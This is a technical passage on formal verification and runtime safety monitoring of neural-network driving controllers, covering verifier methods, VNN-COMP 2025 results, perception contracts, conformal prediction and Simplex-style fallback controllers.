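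Bombarda and colleagues also verified their program, but proved something narrower than Prebet and colleagues did. They showed that the program gives the order to slow down whenever the gap is too short. They didn't prove that the order prevents a collision, and in the supplied simulator settings it could make a car accelerate.

### The gap between the model and the simulator

Some of the second network's crashes seemed to contradict the theorem, because our car would have crashed even if it had braked as hard as it could. This happened in 181 cases in ordinary traffic and 40 behind a braking car. The cause was that the simulator moves the cars in short jumps instead of continuously, and the small errors add up. With shorter jumps, braking as hard as possible prevented the crash in all of these cases, although the network's own choice still led to a crash in almost all of them.

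The simulator also sometimes produced speeds outside the model's limits. These speeds would have switched the shield off, so the researchers relaxed its speed check. A shield of this kind normally also checks whether the other cars behave as the model predicts. The researchers dropped most of this check because the simulator differed from the model so much that the check would have disabled the shield most of the time.

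The runs with the monitor and the shield are therefore good test results, but the theorem alone doesn't guarantee them, because the simulated cars didn't fully satisfy its assumptions. Prebet and colleagues conclude that the current highway-env is not a reliable basis for training safe controllers. They also acknowledge that when the model and a simulator differ, the model isn't always right. They trusted the model here because it followed the written specification, but both the model and the simulator could be wrong about a real road.

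### What the proof assumes

- The controller knows the exact positions and speeds. In the earlier example, our car stopped 3.3 m behind the other. If it had measured a gap of 70 m when the true gap was 65 m, it would have hit the stopped car at about 11 km/h.
- Our car can always brake at b or harder, and its controller makes a decision at least every T seconds. The braking force and reaction time can vary within these limits.
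- The car ahead stays in its lane, doesn't reverse and never brakes harder than B. A car that crashes into something can stop much faster than that. To rule out such pile-ups in the verification with several cars, the researchers assumed that each car ahead was faster than the one behind it.
- No car cuts in, and the road is straight.
- The trip starts in a state from which braking would prevent a collision.
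- The computer calculates with perfect precision.

*Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) relaxes the assumptions of exact measurement and perfect calculation. It treats driving as a game in which the controller chooses actions and an opponent adds errors to the measurements, actions and calculations. The proof shows that the car stays safe as long as the errors remain below a given limit. This would cover a distance sensor that is always accurate to within half a metre, but not one that occasionally misses a car completely.

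### More lanes, pedestrians and cameras

On a road with several lanes, another driver can break the invariant by cutting in. Suppose our car and another are both travelling at 25 m/s, and the other cuts in 30 m ahead of ours. The invariant requires 42 m. If the other car immediately brakes at 5 m/s² and ours brakes at 3 m/s², ours hits it at about 30 km/h. A proof for several lanes would have to assume limits on how other cars cut in, or require our car to leave room for them. It would also have to cover sideways motion and include a fallback that works halfway through a lane change.

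Bombarda and colleagues also tested their program on three lanes, where one crash remained. The network and the program received data on only the four nearest cars ahead, across all lanes. These didn't include the nearest car in our car's own lane until our car was overtaking another, which was too late to avoid the crash. No crash occurred when the program made two decisions a second, but the underlying problem was the missing data.

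Proofs for lane changes are still a research goal. *Correct-by-construction solution for autonomous driving*, a page in the EU's CORDIS research database, describes CertiLane, a project that aims to build a lane-change planner and controller with safety evidence that a computer can check.

Covering pedestrians would require a model in which they can move in any direction, with a limit on how quickly they can step into the road. The car may also have to slow down before anyone is visible, as in the earlier examples with parked cars. The invariant would therefore have to limit the car's speed, and the controller would need input showing where a parked car or a wall could be hiding someone.

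The highway network receives up to 25 numbers with a physical meaning, so the invariant can define exactly which inputs the verifier has to check. A camera-based network receives images, and nobody has a formula that picks out all the images that show a car 70 m ahead travelling at 25 m/s. Developers could leave such a network unverified and check its actions with a monitor that measures distance and speed separately, for example by radar. The monitor's formula would stay the same however large the network was, but the guarantee would depend on a proven limit on the radar's errors.

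## Transformers and other large planners: where proofs stop

Prebet and colleagues checked highway-driving networks with at most 512 ReLUs and 25 input numbers. Qwen-Drive-1.0, the vision-language-action model discussed earlier, has about five billion parameters and takes images from three cameras. A similar proof for such a model is hard because verifiers lose precision on large networks, especially those with attention, and because nobody has defined in terms of pixels what the network should do.

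### How a verifier works

A network verifier takes a set of inputs, usually a range for each input number, and tries to prove that some quantity F(x) is positive for every input x in the set. F might be the distance between the planned path and the road edge. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, does this.

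The program breaks F into simple steps, such as additions, multiplications and ReLUs. It bounds each step above and below by linear functions, then combines these into a linear lower bound for the whole calculation, F(x) ≥ a·x + b. The smallest value of this bound is easy to find, because it occurs where each input with a positive coefficient is at the lower end of its range and each input with a negative coefficient is at the upper end. If that value is above zero, the property holds for every input in the set.

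For example, suppose a network turns one input x into an acceleration

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5),

and we want to prove that f never exceeds 0.6 when x is between −1 and 1. The true maximum is 0.5.

- **Ranges only.** The first ReLU is at most 1 and the second is at least 0, so f is at most 1. This is too loose.
- **Linear bounds.** Over this range, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(x − 0.5) is at least c·(x − 0.5) for any slope c between 0 and 1. With c = 0.5, the terms in x cancel and f is at most 0.75. This is tighter but still too loose.
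- **Splitting.** If x is at most 0, both ReLUs output zero, so f is zero. If x is at least 0, the first ReLU outputs x itself, and c = 1 gives f ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. Both halves satisfy the limit, which completes the proof.

The α in the program's name stands for adjustable slopes like c, which the program tunes automatically, and the β stands for the way it builds the splits into the bounds. It keeps splitting the pieces whose bounds are too loose, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once. The program ends with a proof or a counterexample unless it reaches the time limit first, in which case it gives no answer, which doesn't mean that the network is unsafe.

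Splitting input ranges works well when a network has only a few inputs. But a 32 × 32 colour image consists of 3,072 numbers, and halving the range of each number once would produce about 10⁹²⁵ pieces. For images, verifiers therefore usually split on whether a particular ReLU is active.

### Why attention is hard to bound

A transformer also consists of simple steps, so α,β-CROWN accepts it as input, but the bounds are much looser. An ordinary layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, which linear bounds describe exactly. Attention multiplies queries by keys, and both depend on the input, so linear bounds can only approximate the product.

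Suppose an entry of a query and an entry of a key each lie between −1 and 1. When both are zero, their product is zero, but linear bounds that hold over the full ranges must allow every value from −1 to 1 at that point. Splitting both ranges in half cuts this gap to a quarter but creates four cases to check. An attention score is a sum of many such products.

The softmax then turns the scores into weights by dividing each exponential by the sum of them all, so every weight depends on every score. With two scores s₁ and s₂, the first weight is

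1/(1 + exp(s₂ − s₁)).

If each score lies between −1 and 1 and the verifier treats them as independent, their difference can be anything from −2 to 2, so the verifier bounds the weight between 0.12 and 0.88. But if the scores are always equal, perhaps because a brighter image raises both by the same amount, the weight is exactly 0.5, and the interval's entire width comes from treating them as independent.

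A verifier loses more precision if it also ignores that the attention weights add up to one. Suppose both tokens have the value 10. Their weighted average must be 10, but if each weight could independently be anything from 0.12 to 0.88, the result could be anything from 2.4 to 17.6. Linear bounds can preserve some of these relationships but not all, because products and exponentials are non-linear.

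The slack from one layer widens the input ranges of the next. Suppose that, from the second layer on, both scores equal 4·(w − 0.5), where w is the first weight in the previous layer. If the two scores in the first layer are also equal, every weight in the network is exactly 0.5. But if a verifier treats the scores as independent and starts with a range of ±0.01 for each, the range it calculates roughly doubles with each layer at first and reaches ±1.1 by the eighth. It can then establish only that the eighth layer's weights are between 0.10 and 0.90.

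### What the 2025 competition verified

VNN-COMP is an annual competition for network verifiers. In 2025, seven tools competed on 25 sets of problems, each problem consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that α,β-CROWN came first. The table shows how it did on five of the sets, where "solved" means that it found either a proof or a counterexample:

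| Networks | Parameters | Varying inputs | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, advice to pilots on avoiding other aircraft | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| Generated images of a car ahead | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 21 of 21 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

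Verification tools have become much faster at checking the ACAS Xu properties. When researchers first checked them, runs took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2025, three tools solved all 186 cases within the limit of 116 seconds each. α,β-CROWN needed about 8 seconds for several of the first cases.

The vision transformers are very small, with two or three layers and three attention heads. The α,β-CROWN team, who designed them, also replaced standard layer normalisation, which divides by a quantity calculated from the input, with a version that uses fixed numbers after training. They took this change from *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi et al., 2020), which began the work on verifying transformers.

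For each of these problems, the tools had 100 seconds to prove that the network's label for an image stays the same if no colour value changes by more than 1/255 of its full range. α,β-CROWN proved 125 cases (62.5%), while the next best tools, PyRAT and NeuralSAT, proved 83 and 67. These were the harder cases, because the designers had removed images that a simple method could already verify, as well as those for which an attack found a counterexample. The proofs don't establish that the labels are correct, and the two networks classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

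Qwen-Drive-1.0 has about 66,000 times as many parameters as the larger of these transformers. Its planner refines each path in ten steps, so a verifier would have to propagate bounds through the planner ten times.

Whether a network can be verified depends on more than its number of parameters. VGG16 has 138 million, but it has no attention, and the properties verified for it allow only slight changes to the input image, in some cases to a single pixel. Controllers are harder to verify because the network's output moves the vehicle and so changes its next input. Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) put the practical limit for neural controllers at a few hundred neurons in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*. When they tried to verify a planner with three layers of 256 neurons each, the calculated region of possible positions grew without limit, even though the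 simulated vehicles stayed close together.

Verifiers can also contain bugs. Every problem in one set of 50 had a hidden counterexample, so any reported proof would be wrong. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but NeuralSAT reported 12 proofs and CORA reported 18. Kaulen and colleagues want future tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

### No definition of a pedestrian in pixels

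Even a perfect verifier can only prove a property that someone has specified formally, and nobody has a formula for all the images that show a pedestrian in the car's path. In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) makes the same point about recognising dogs and cats, arguing that anyone who could write down the definition probably wouldn't need a neural network.

Researchers therefore verify properties that they can define, most often robustness, which means that small changes to an image don't change the answer. The transformer proofs allow pixels to change by only 1/255 of their full range. If a pedestrian in a dark coat takes one step to the left in front of a pale wall, some pixels change by more than half of their range, over a hundred times that limit. A proof for the image before the step therefore doesn't apply to the image after it.

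Another set of problems in the competition uses realistic camera movements instead of arbitrary changes to pixels. The task is to determine whether a network still recognises an indoor object when the camera moves slightly, and α,β-CROWN proved that it does in 94 of 100 cases. But the movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance a car at 50 km/h covers in less than a millionth of a second.

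A more ambitious approach uses a second network to define the images. For the problems with a car ahead, the designers trained a generator that takes a distance and four numbers describing the surroundings, and produces a camera image of a car at that distance. "A car 20 m ahead" is then defined as every image the generator can produce for that distance. Another network estimates the distance from the image, and the verifier checks whether the estimate stays close to the requested distance across a small range of inputs.

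Because only five inputs varied, α,β-CROWN could settle all 21 cases, proving nine and finding counterexamples for the other twelve. The nine proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, so they don't apply to a car with a mattress on the roof if the generator never produces one.

### Perception contracts

A perception contract states how accurate the perception system has to be, so engineers do not have to define the images. Engineers first prove that the controller is safe as long as its measurements stay within certain error limits. They then look for evidence that the perception network meets those limits.

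The highway controller from the previous section may hold its speed when both cars are at 25 m/s and the gap is over 67 m. If speed measurements are exact and the contract guarantees that the measured gap never exceeds the true gap by more than 3 m, the controller must measure a gap of more than 70 m before it holds its speed. The true gap is then over 67 m, so the original proof still applies. The contract limits only the error in the measured gap, so it works equally well for a small network and for a transformer with billions of parameters.

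The contract can also vary with conditions. It might allow an error of 3 m in daylight and 8 m at dusk, so the car would need a measured gap of 75 m at dusk. This gives the network's developers a target they can test and shows how much driving performance they would gain from better perception.

Engineers still have to show that the network satisfies the contract. For generated images, a verifier can sometimes prove this, as in the nine cases above. For real images, they have to compare the network's measurements with a more accurate reference, which gives a statistical bound on how often the network violates the contract. Consecutive video frames are far from independent, so the 3/n formula used for Waymo's crash record would give a bound that is too low.

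The combined claim is therefore a proof for the controller and a statistical bound for the perception network. The tests used to derive that bound can miss a failure like Car B's.

### Verifying the controller that follows the plan

Nath and colleagues deal with the planner's size in another way. They use a large generative model to produce a path, treat the path as a fixed list of points, and verify the small controller that follows it. The planner's size doesn't matter because the planner has finished running before verification begins.

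The controller is a network with, in most experiments, two hidden layers of eight neurons each. At every time step, it receives the differences between the vehicle's current state and the next few points on the path, and it outputs a control command. The vehicle then moves according to

x_{k+1} = f(x_k, π(e_k), w_k),

where x_k is the vehicle's state at step k, e_k is the list of differences, π is the controller, f is a model of how the vehicle moves, and w_k is a disturbance that stays within known limits.

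The researchers chain 100 of these steps into one calculation. They give the bounding software behind α,β-CROWN a range of starting states and disturbances, and for each step it calculates a box that contains every state the vehicle could reach. If no box touches an obstacle and the last box lies inside the goal region, the vehicle can follow the path safely from every starting state in the range.

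They verify many paths in advance and store the ones that pass. When the vehicle is ready to move, the planner proposes a new path and the vehicle follows the stored path closest to that proposal, so it only follows verified paths.

### How well it worked

The tests used a wheeled robot and quadcopters, mostly in simulation. A diffusion model proposed 126 paths for a simulated quadcopter, of which 78.5% were safe to follow as drawn and 94.4% were safe with the tracking controller. For a planner based on flow matching, a related technique, the rates were 68.5% and 81.5% of 108 paths. Using only stored paths raised the rate to 100%, which was proved for the chosen starting range and motion model.

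The improvement was larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose vision-language model that proposed paths from an image and a written instruction. In simulation, the controller followed Gemini's paths safely in 16% of 50 trials. With verified paths, the rate was again 100%. A physical wheeled robot running the controller also followed two of Gemini's paths between items of food and stayed within the calculated boxes.

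In another test, a quadcopter hit an obstacle in seven of a million simulated flights along one path, a rate low enough for sampling to miss. The calculated boxes overlapped the obstacle, so the method would have rejected the path without any of those simulations. The overlap shows only that the method could not prove the path safe, because the boxes are larger than the region the vehicle can reach. Nath and colleagues say it certifies that a collision is possible, but here the evidence for that is the seven simulated collisions.

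### What the method leaves open

Calculating the boxes is too slow for a car in traffic, which has to replan within a fraction of a second. It took about 101 seconds for ten seconds of driving by the wheeled robot, and about 36 minutes for five seconds of flight by a quadcopter in three dimensions. Once the boxes exist, checking them against a new arrangement of obstacles takes only about 0.12 seconds, which helps if something blocks the usual route. The obstacles in these experiments stood still, so for traffic the method would also need limits on where every other road user could be at each step, like the assumptions in RSS.

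The proof also covers only 100 steps. Unlike the highway invariant's guarantee, this one ends when the vehicle reaches its goal region, so the next path must start from a state that another proof covers.

The controller receives the vehicle's exact state, and the researchers supply the positions of the obstacles. If those positions leave out a pedestrian, the proof doesn't rule out hitting that person. In some experiments, the motion model f was itself a neural network trained on simulated data, so the proof applied to that network and not directly to the vehicle.

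Replacing the planner's path with one from the verified library can make the car less safe by removing a correct reaction. Suppose the planner detects a person lying on the road and proposes to stop, but the map doesn't include the person. Every stored path ends in the goal region, so the one closest to the planner's proposal may go over the person.

A larger library reduces this problem only slowly. Nath and colleagues prove that if a fraction p of the planner's paths are close enough to the one it proposes, then after C random draws the library contains a similar path with probability at least 1 − exp(−p·C). The proof assumes no disturbances and that the similar paths also pass verification. For p = 5%, 60 draws give a 95% chance. For p = 1/10,000, the same chance requires about 30,000 draws, and verifying them one after another at 100 seconds each would take five weeks. The unusual manoeuvres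 that matter most in an emergency are therefore the least likely to be in the library.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a statistical guarantee for a model of any size. It needs only the model's predictions and a set of examples with known answers, not the model's parameters.

Suppose a network predicts where a pedestrian will be in two seconds. Engineers test it on 99 pedestrians and measure how far off each prediction was. If the 95th smallest error is 1.2 m, they draw a circle with a radius of 1.2 m around every new prediction. The next pedestrian then has at least a 95% chance of being inside the circle.

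If the new pedestrian is like the others, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted list, so it has a 95% chance of falling within the first 95. For n examples and an allowed miss rate of δ, the engineers use the error at position (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. The guarantee holds even if the network predicts very poorly, but the circles will then be large.

The guarantee is an average over all pedestrians and all sets of test examples. If children make up 4% of pedestrians, the circles could miss every child and still cover 95% of people overall. Separate circles for children would fix this if the engineers thought of the category and the system can recognise a child.

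A new case is "like the others" if it is exchangeable with them, meaning that the examples and the new case would be just as probable in any other order. This assumption is reasonable for pedestrians picked at random from the same recordings, but much less so for a car that acts on the predictions.

Suppose the recorded cars passed pedestrians at 3 m, but a new planner, given circles of 1.2 m, passes them at 1.5 m. Some people now jump back or start running, which they never did in the recordings, so the errors grow and the 95% guarantee no longer applies. Engineers could collect new examples with the new planner and recalculate the circles, but the new circles would change how the car drives, which would again change how people react.

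The situations in a single drive also aren't exchangeable, because each follows from the one before. If the network misjudges a pedestrian in one frame, it will probably misjudge them in the next. At ten predictions per second, a 5% miss rate allows an average of 30 misses a minute. If we bound the chance of any miss in that minute by adding up the individual risks, keeping it to 5% or less requires a miss rate of at most one in 12,000 per prediction, which takes at least 11,999 calibration examples.

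Adaptive conformal prediction relaxes the assumption by enlarging the circles after a miss and shrinking them slightly after a success. Nath and colleagues point out that this gives only a weaker guarantee, about long-run average coverage. A car could meet it by predicting perfectly on empty roads, even if most of its misses happened at busy crossings.

One result from VNN-COMP shows why a statistical guarantee shouldn't count as a proof. The team behind the tool NNV had added a method for large networks based on conformal prediction. On the CIFAR-100 image classifiers, NNV reported 190 of 200 properties as proved, while α,β-CROWN proved 100. In the competition's second tally, which allowed for tiny rounding differences, 19 of NNV's 190 claims were wrong. Kaulen and colleagues don't say which of NNV's methods produced these results, but it was probably conformal prediction.

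## A simple controller that can overrule the learned one

Nobody can yet verify a driving model with billions of parameters, but engineers can put a small program between the model and the brakes. In the Simplex architecture, an unverified complex controller drives the car, a simple controller with a safety proof stands by, and switching logic chooses between them. Engineers first used this design to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update controllers while a system was running, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). *Certified Control*, by Chow, Richmond and colleagues, describes a similar arrangement in the Boeing 777. The aircraft's complex main controller runs alongside a second one, based on the control laws of the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the 747's limits.

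The switching logic is a runtime monitor, like the one that checked the highway network's actions. The proof only has to cover the monitor and the simple controller, so the learned model can be any size and can change with every software update.

### Switching while there is still a way out

The simple controller can keep the car safe only if it takes over early enough. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) uses the term "recoverable region" for the set of states from which the simple controller can still keep the system safe. In its example, a rover's safe controller brakes at full force, so the region contains every state in which the rover still has room to stop.

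Suppose a car at 20 m/s (72 km/h) approaches a stationary lorry and can brake at 6 m/s². It needs 33.3 m to stop once the brakes take hold, but the monitor has to act earlier because of delays. If it checks the car every 0.1 seconds and the brakes take another 0.2 seconds to respond, the learned controller might accelerate at 2 m/s² for 0.3 seconds. The car would cover 6.1 m and reach 20.6 m/s, from which it needs 35.4 m to stop. The monitor therefore has to switch to braking while the gap is still about 41.5 m. If the brakes take hold at 20 m/s with only 30 m left, the car hits the lorry at 23 km/h.

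At each check, the monitor computes whether the simple controller could still stop the car if the learned one acted for one more period. If it could, the learned controller keeps control. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over. The car therefore never leaves the recoverable region. The proof uses the same kind of induction as the highway proof, where runtime checks from KeYmaera X served as the monitor.

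*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes two ways to make the check. Engineers can calculate a safe set of states in advance, or the monitor can simulate the backup controller a short way into the future at each check. These precalculated sets are usually smaller than the true ones because the calculation has to be conservative, so the monitor sometimes takes over when it doesn't need to.

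The monitor also needs a rule for handing control back. If it used 41.5 m as the limit in both directions, control could switch back and forth several times a second. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the learned controller regains control only when the system is safe and stable.

### Supervised lane changes

*Runtime Safety Assurance for Learning-enabled Control of Autonomous Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2021) applies this design to a car in a system called Simplex-Drive. The main controller is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The safe controller uses velocity obstacles, and a verified unit switches control between them.

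A velocity obstacle is the set of velocities that would make our car collide with another road user that keeps its current velocity. The safe controller picks a velocity outside this set. Suppose a car in the next lane is 12 m behind ours, measured between their centres, and 5 m/s faster. Both cars are 5 m long and 2 m wide, and their centres are 3.5 m apart sideways. The other car will be alongside ours from 1.4 to 3.4 seconds from now. If we move towards its lane at 1 m/s, the cars overlap sideways after 1.5 seconds and collide, so this velocity is in the set. At 0.4 m/s, they would overlap sideways only after 3.75 seconds, by which time the other car has passed.

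But the other driver might slow down after two seconds and stay alongside. Our car then has to notice the change and stop moving sideways before the cars touch. A proof that uses velocity obstacles therefore needs a limit on how much other drivers can change their speed and direction between checks.

Chen and colleagues formally proved that Simplex-Drive works correctly. They also simulated lane changes in dense traffic and reported that the car always stayed safe without losing performance, even when the learned policy would have left the safe states. *Runtime assurance of learning based lane changing control* proves a similar result for its switching logic, and its simulated car still drove fairly efficiently in light and heavy highway traffic.

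These simulations cover one kind of manoeuvre, so any wider claim must rest on the proofs and their assumptions. *SL1-Simplex* (2020), a related design that regulates a car's speed, lists accurate sensor detection of the driving environment as its first assumption.

### Correcting a single command

A monitor can also act as a filter that changes an unsafe command as little as possible, rather than replacing the learned controller completely. In *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026) built such a filter for TFv6, an imitation-learning policy that uses cameras, lidar and radar. They left the network's parameters unchanged.

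The guard reads TFv6's detected objects, scene map and planned path, along with the radar measurements. Five rules then limit the command. Four limit acceleration to prevent collisions on the planned path, speeding, running red lights and endangering pedestrians. The fifth limits steering at high speed.

Several rules first calculate the highest speed from which the car could stop within the available distance. For a distance d and a deceleration a, this speed is √(2·a·d), so with 12 m available and braking at 6 m/s², it is 12 m/s. If the car is going faster than that, the guard makes it brake, and brake harder the further it is over the limit. If TFv6 outputs 60% throttle with a slight left turn and the rules require at least 30% braking, the car brakes at 30% and still makes the turn.

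The researchers tested the guard in the simulator CARLA on 100 short routes with unfamiliar hazards, driving each route three times:

| Result on unfamiliar routes | TFv6 alone | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Hit a pedestrian | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Hit a fixed obstacle | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| Hit a vehicle | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Drove too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% |
| Driving score | 79.5 | 80.0 |

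The paper's headline 15% gain in success rate is relative, and the absolute rise is 10.6 percentage points. The driving score hardly changed because it penalises lost progress as well as collisions. The number of drives with a pedestrian collision fell from 19 to 9. If the drives were independent, chance alone would produce a split at least that favourable about 4% of the time. The figures for TFv6 on its own come from a public leaderboard, so small differences in how the two sets of tests were run may have contributed to the improvement.

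Patiño Idarraga and colleagues call the corrections "safe by construction", provided that perception reports the hazard correctly. But they don't prove that the car always stops in time. When the car is at exactly the calculated speed limit, the formula forbids acceleration but doesn't require braking. The limit falls as the car coasts towards the hazard, so the car exceeds it a moment later. Whether it then stops in time depends on the safety margins and on how quickly the braking builds up.

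### Taking over until the danger has passed

Wang, Lu and colleagues' *ARGUS*, from Fudan University in Shanghai, takes over the driving for longer. Its monitor predicts how the car and other road users will move over the next three seconds. It enlarges the predicted outlines of vehicles over time to allow for errors, and assumes that pedestrians keep the same speed and direction. The monitor treats a predicted collision as a hazard only if its expected time is no later than in the previous frame.

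The monitor takes over when it has found a collision hazard in more than a set number of recent frames, and hands control back after an unbroken run of safe frames. This keeps a single bad reading from triggering a needless takeover, but it also delays the monitor's response to real hazards. If the monitor needed five hazardous frames at 20 frames a second, it would wait about 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 15 m/s travels 3 m.

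The fallback first looks for a path around the obstacle, then sets the speed with a standard car-following formula:

acceleration = a·(1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²), where s* = s₀ + v·T + v·Δv/(2√(ab)).

In this formula, v is the car's speed, v₀ its desired speed, s the gap to whatever is ahead and Δv the speed at which the gap closes. The other values are the smallest acceptable gap s₀, the desired time gap T, the maximum acceleration a and a comfortable braking rate b. With v₀ = 15 m/s, s₀ = 2 m, T = 1.5 s, a = 1.5 m/s² and b = 2 m/s², the formula gives braking of 6.7 m/s² for a car travelling at 10 m/s with a stationary obstacle 20 m ahead. The fallback therefore brakes early and hard, since stopping within 20 m requires only 2.5 m/s².

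In tests with three end-to-end driving systems, ARGUS prevented 64% of violations and raised the driving score by 150% on average. Some of that gain may have come from getting stalled cars moving again, since ARGUS takes over when a car stalls and the score also rewards progress.

A monitor can also check whether the car will complete its task. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, gave a simulated car faulty instructions that made it skip required checkpoints, enter restricted areas or run out of its travel budget. Their monitor predicts several steps ahead and replaces a command if it would lead to an unsafe state or make the mission impossible. Over 108 runs, this raised the success rate from 44% to 73%. An adapted version of Simplex-Drive stayed at 44% and detected none of the mission faults, but its specification concerns collisions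 and doesn't cover faults such as skipped checkpoints.

The monitor failed in 30 runs. In 24 of these, the car broke a driving safety limit, such as the minimum distance to another vehicle. The fallback activated in all 30 but could not rescue the run. A proof of the kind Simplex requires would have to show that the fallback can still succeed whenever the monitor switches to it.

The monitor worked better when it predicted further ahead. With a one-step prediction, it acted late and used the fallback about 17 times per run, and 52% of runs succeeded. With a four-step prediction, it used the fallback about five times per run, and 72% succeeded.

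The guard, ARGUS and the mission monitor therefore improve results in simulation, but there is no proof that the whole car avoids collisions. The same is true of *DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026), which added safety penalties to a planner's training and made the planner choose the safest of several slightly different paths while driving. Catastrophic failures on the NAVSIM benchmark, such as collisions and road departures, fell from 653 to 340 out of 12,146 scenes, but 2.8% of the scenes still ended in such a failure.

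### The price of restricting the car

David Manheim's plan for provably safe cars, described earlier, relies on a gate that restricts what a learned driver can do. One critic objected that the gate would either restrict the car so much that it drove badly or permit actions nobody had proved safe. Manheim replied that a car staying in its lane essentially needs only a limit on its speed, and a car changing lanes needs a simple check of distances, both of which are easy to verify.

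According to Chow and colleagues, a monitor should be simple enough to verify, intervene only when necessary, and prevent collisions in a wide range of ordinary conditions. They argue that a conventional monitor can't meet all three requirements, because telling dangerous situations from harmless ones requires perception software that is too complex to verify.

Their example is a monitor that brakes when at least 10% of the lidar points ahead are close to the car. It can miss a motorcycle that covers fewer points than that. If engineers lower the threshold enough to catch every motorcycle, falling snow may make the car brake on an empty motorway. Filtering out the snow would solve this, but it would add complexity that someone then has to verify.

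Manheim's reply works well on a single lane with exact measurements. The shield in the highway study prevented every crash in its tests without reducing the reward in ordinary traffic. But a strict version of the rule in another study made the car almost stop driving, so even in this setting the result depends on how the engineers set the limits.

With TFv6, the car has to detect hazards itself. The guard made it drive too slowly on more routes, and timeouts rose by 5 to 8 percentage points. The guard also let through some dangerous commands, since up to 14% of the drives on unfamiliar routes still included a collision. Both parts of the objection therefore apply to some extent, but the car remained drivable. On familiar routes, its success rate fell only from 93.3% to 92.3%, and on another benchmark it fell from 99.0% to 94.8%.

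The number of unnecessary interventions is harder to judge. Tsai and Hariri found that their monitor rejected between 1% and 11% of acceptable commands on average, depending on how far ahead it checked. They did only six runs per setting, so the differences between these averages mean little.

Wang and colleagues report an F3 score of 0.899 for ARGUS's takeover decisions. This score combines the share of necessary takeovers that the monitor makes with the share of its takeovers that are necessary, and gives much more weight to the first. A monitor that made 95% of the necessary takeovers would get this score even if 40% of its takeovers were unnecessary. Giving priority to necessary takeovers may be sensible for safety, but it doesn't address the complaint about bad driving.

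A check on speed and distance is easy to prove correct once the distance is known. Most of the difficulty is in identifying what is in front of the car, and a mistake there can cause both the learned controller and the simple one to fail.

### When both parts miss the same thing

Suppose the learned system makes 100 dangerous mistakes per million hours. If the monitor misses 1% of them, independently of their cause, one per million hours gets through. Now suppose that 20% of the mistakes come from a perception error that also affects the monitor. The monitor misses all 20 of these and 1% of the other 80, so about 21 per million hours get through.

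In general, if the learned system fails at rate λ, a share c of its failures also defeats the monitor, and the monitor misses a share m of the rest, the remaining rate is

λ·(c + (1 − c)·m).

The table gives the failures per million hours that remain in this example:

| Share of failures that affect both | Monitor misses 1% of the rest | Monitor misses 0.1% of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.1 |
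| 5% | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| 20% | 20.8 | 20.1 |

If 20% of failures are shared, making the monitor ten times better at catching the rest hardly helps. To get below two failures per million hours with the original monitor, engineers would have to reduce the shared fraction to about 1%. Testing the monitor separately on correct sensor data can't reveal the shared failures, because those errors occur before the data reach the monitor.

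Several of the designs are vulnerable to such errors. ARGUS's monitor uses a bird's-eye view, which software derives from camera images in realistic tests. The guard for TFv6 uses object detections and a scene map from the network it is supposed to correct. If the network fails to detect a person lying in the road, as in Car B's case, the guard may receive no sign of the person either.

Using different sensors can reduce the overlap. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues let the guard brake for any solid object that the radar detects on the planned path, even if the network hasn't recognised it. In one simulated scene, TFv6 accelerated towards a wall painted to look like an open road, and the guard stopped the car. But radar can miss objects too, and the guard uses TFv6's planned path to decide which radar signals matter.

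Chow and colleagues propose instead that the main system should have to supply evidence that its action is safe. To drive straight on, it selects lidar points that lie beyond the car's stopping distance and cover the lane ahead. Each point shows that nothing blocked the laser on its way there. The monitor checks that the sensor has digitally signed the points, so the main system can't submit fake ones. It also checks that they cover the lane densely enough, which it can do without recognising snow or people.

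If the main system overlooks a person on the road, the laser beams that hit the person return points that are too close. The main system then can't cover that part of the lane with valid points, so the monitor should stop the car. This works only if the lidar is working and its points are dense enough to leave no person-sized gap. The researchers demonstrated the method on a one-tenth-scale remote-controlled car, with confetti as snow. A child behind a parked van could still run into a clear lane, so the monitor would also need the kind of speed limit discussed earlier.

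### Stopping in the wrong place

Many safe controllers stop the car. On a motorway, this can prevent a collision with the car ahead but endanger the cars behind. A driver at 30 m/s (108 km/h) who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 109 m to stop. If a bend or a lorry hides the stationary car until the driver is closer than that, braking alone won't prevent a crash.

Pulling over to the hard shoulder is usually better, but the car has to keep driving for a while to get there. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) therefore gives the car two fallback controllers, one that tries to reach the shoulder and one that only avoids collisions. The paper proves that adding the second doesn't interfere with the first.

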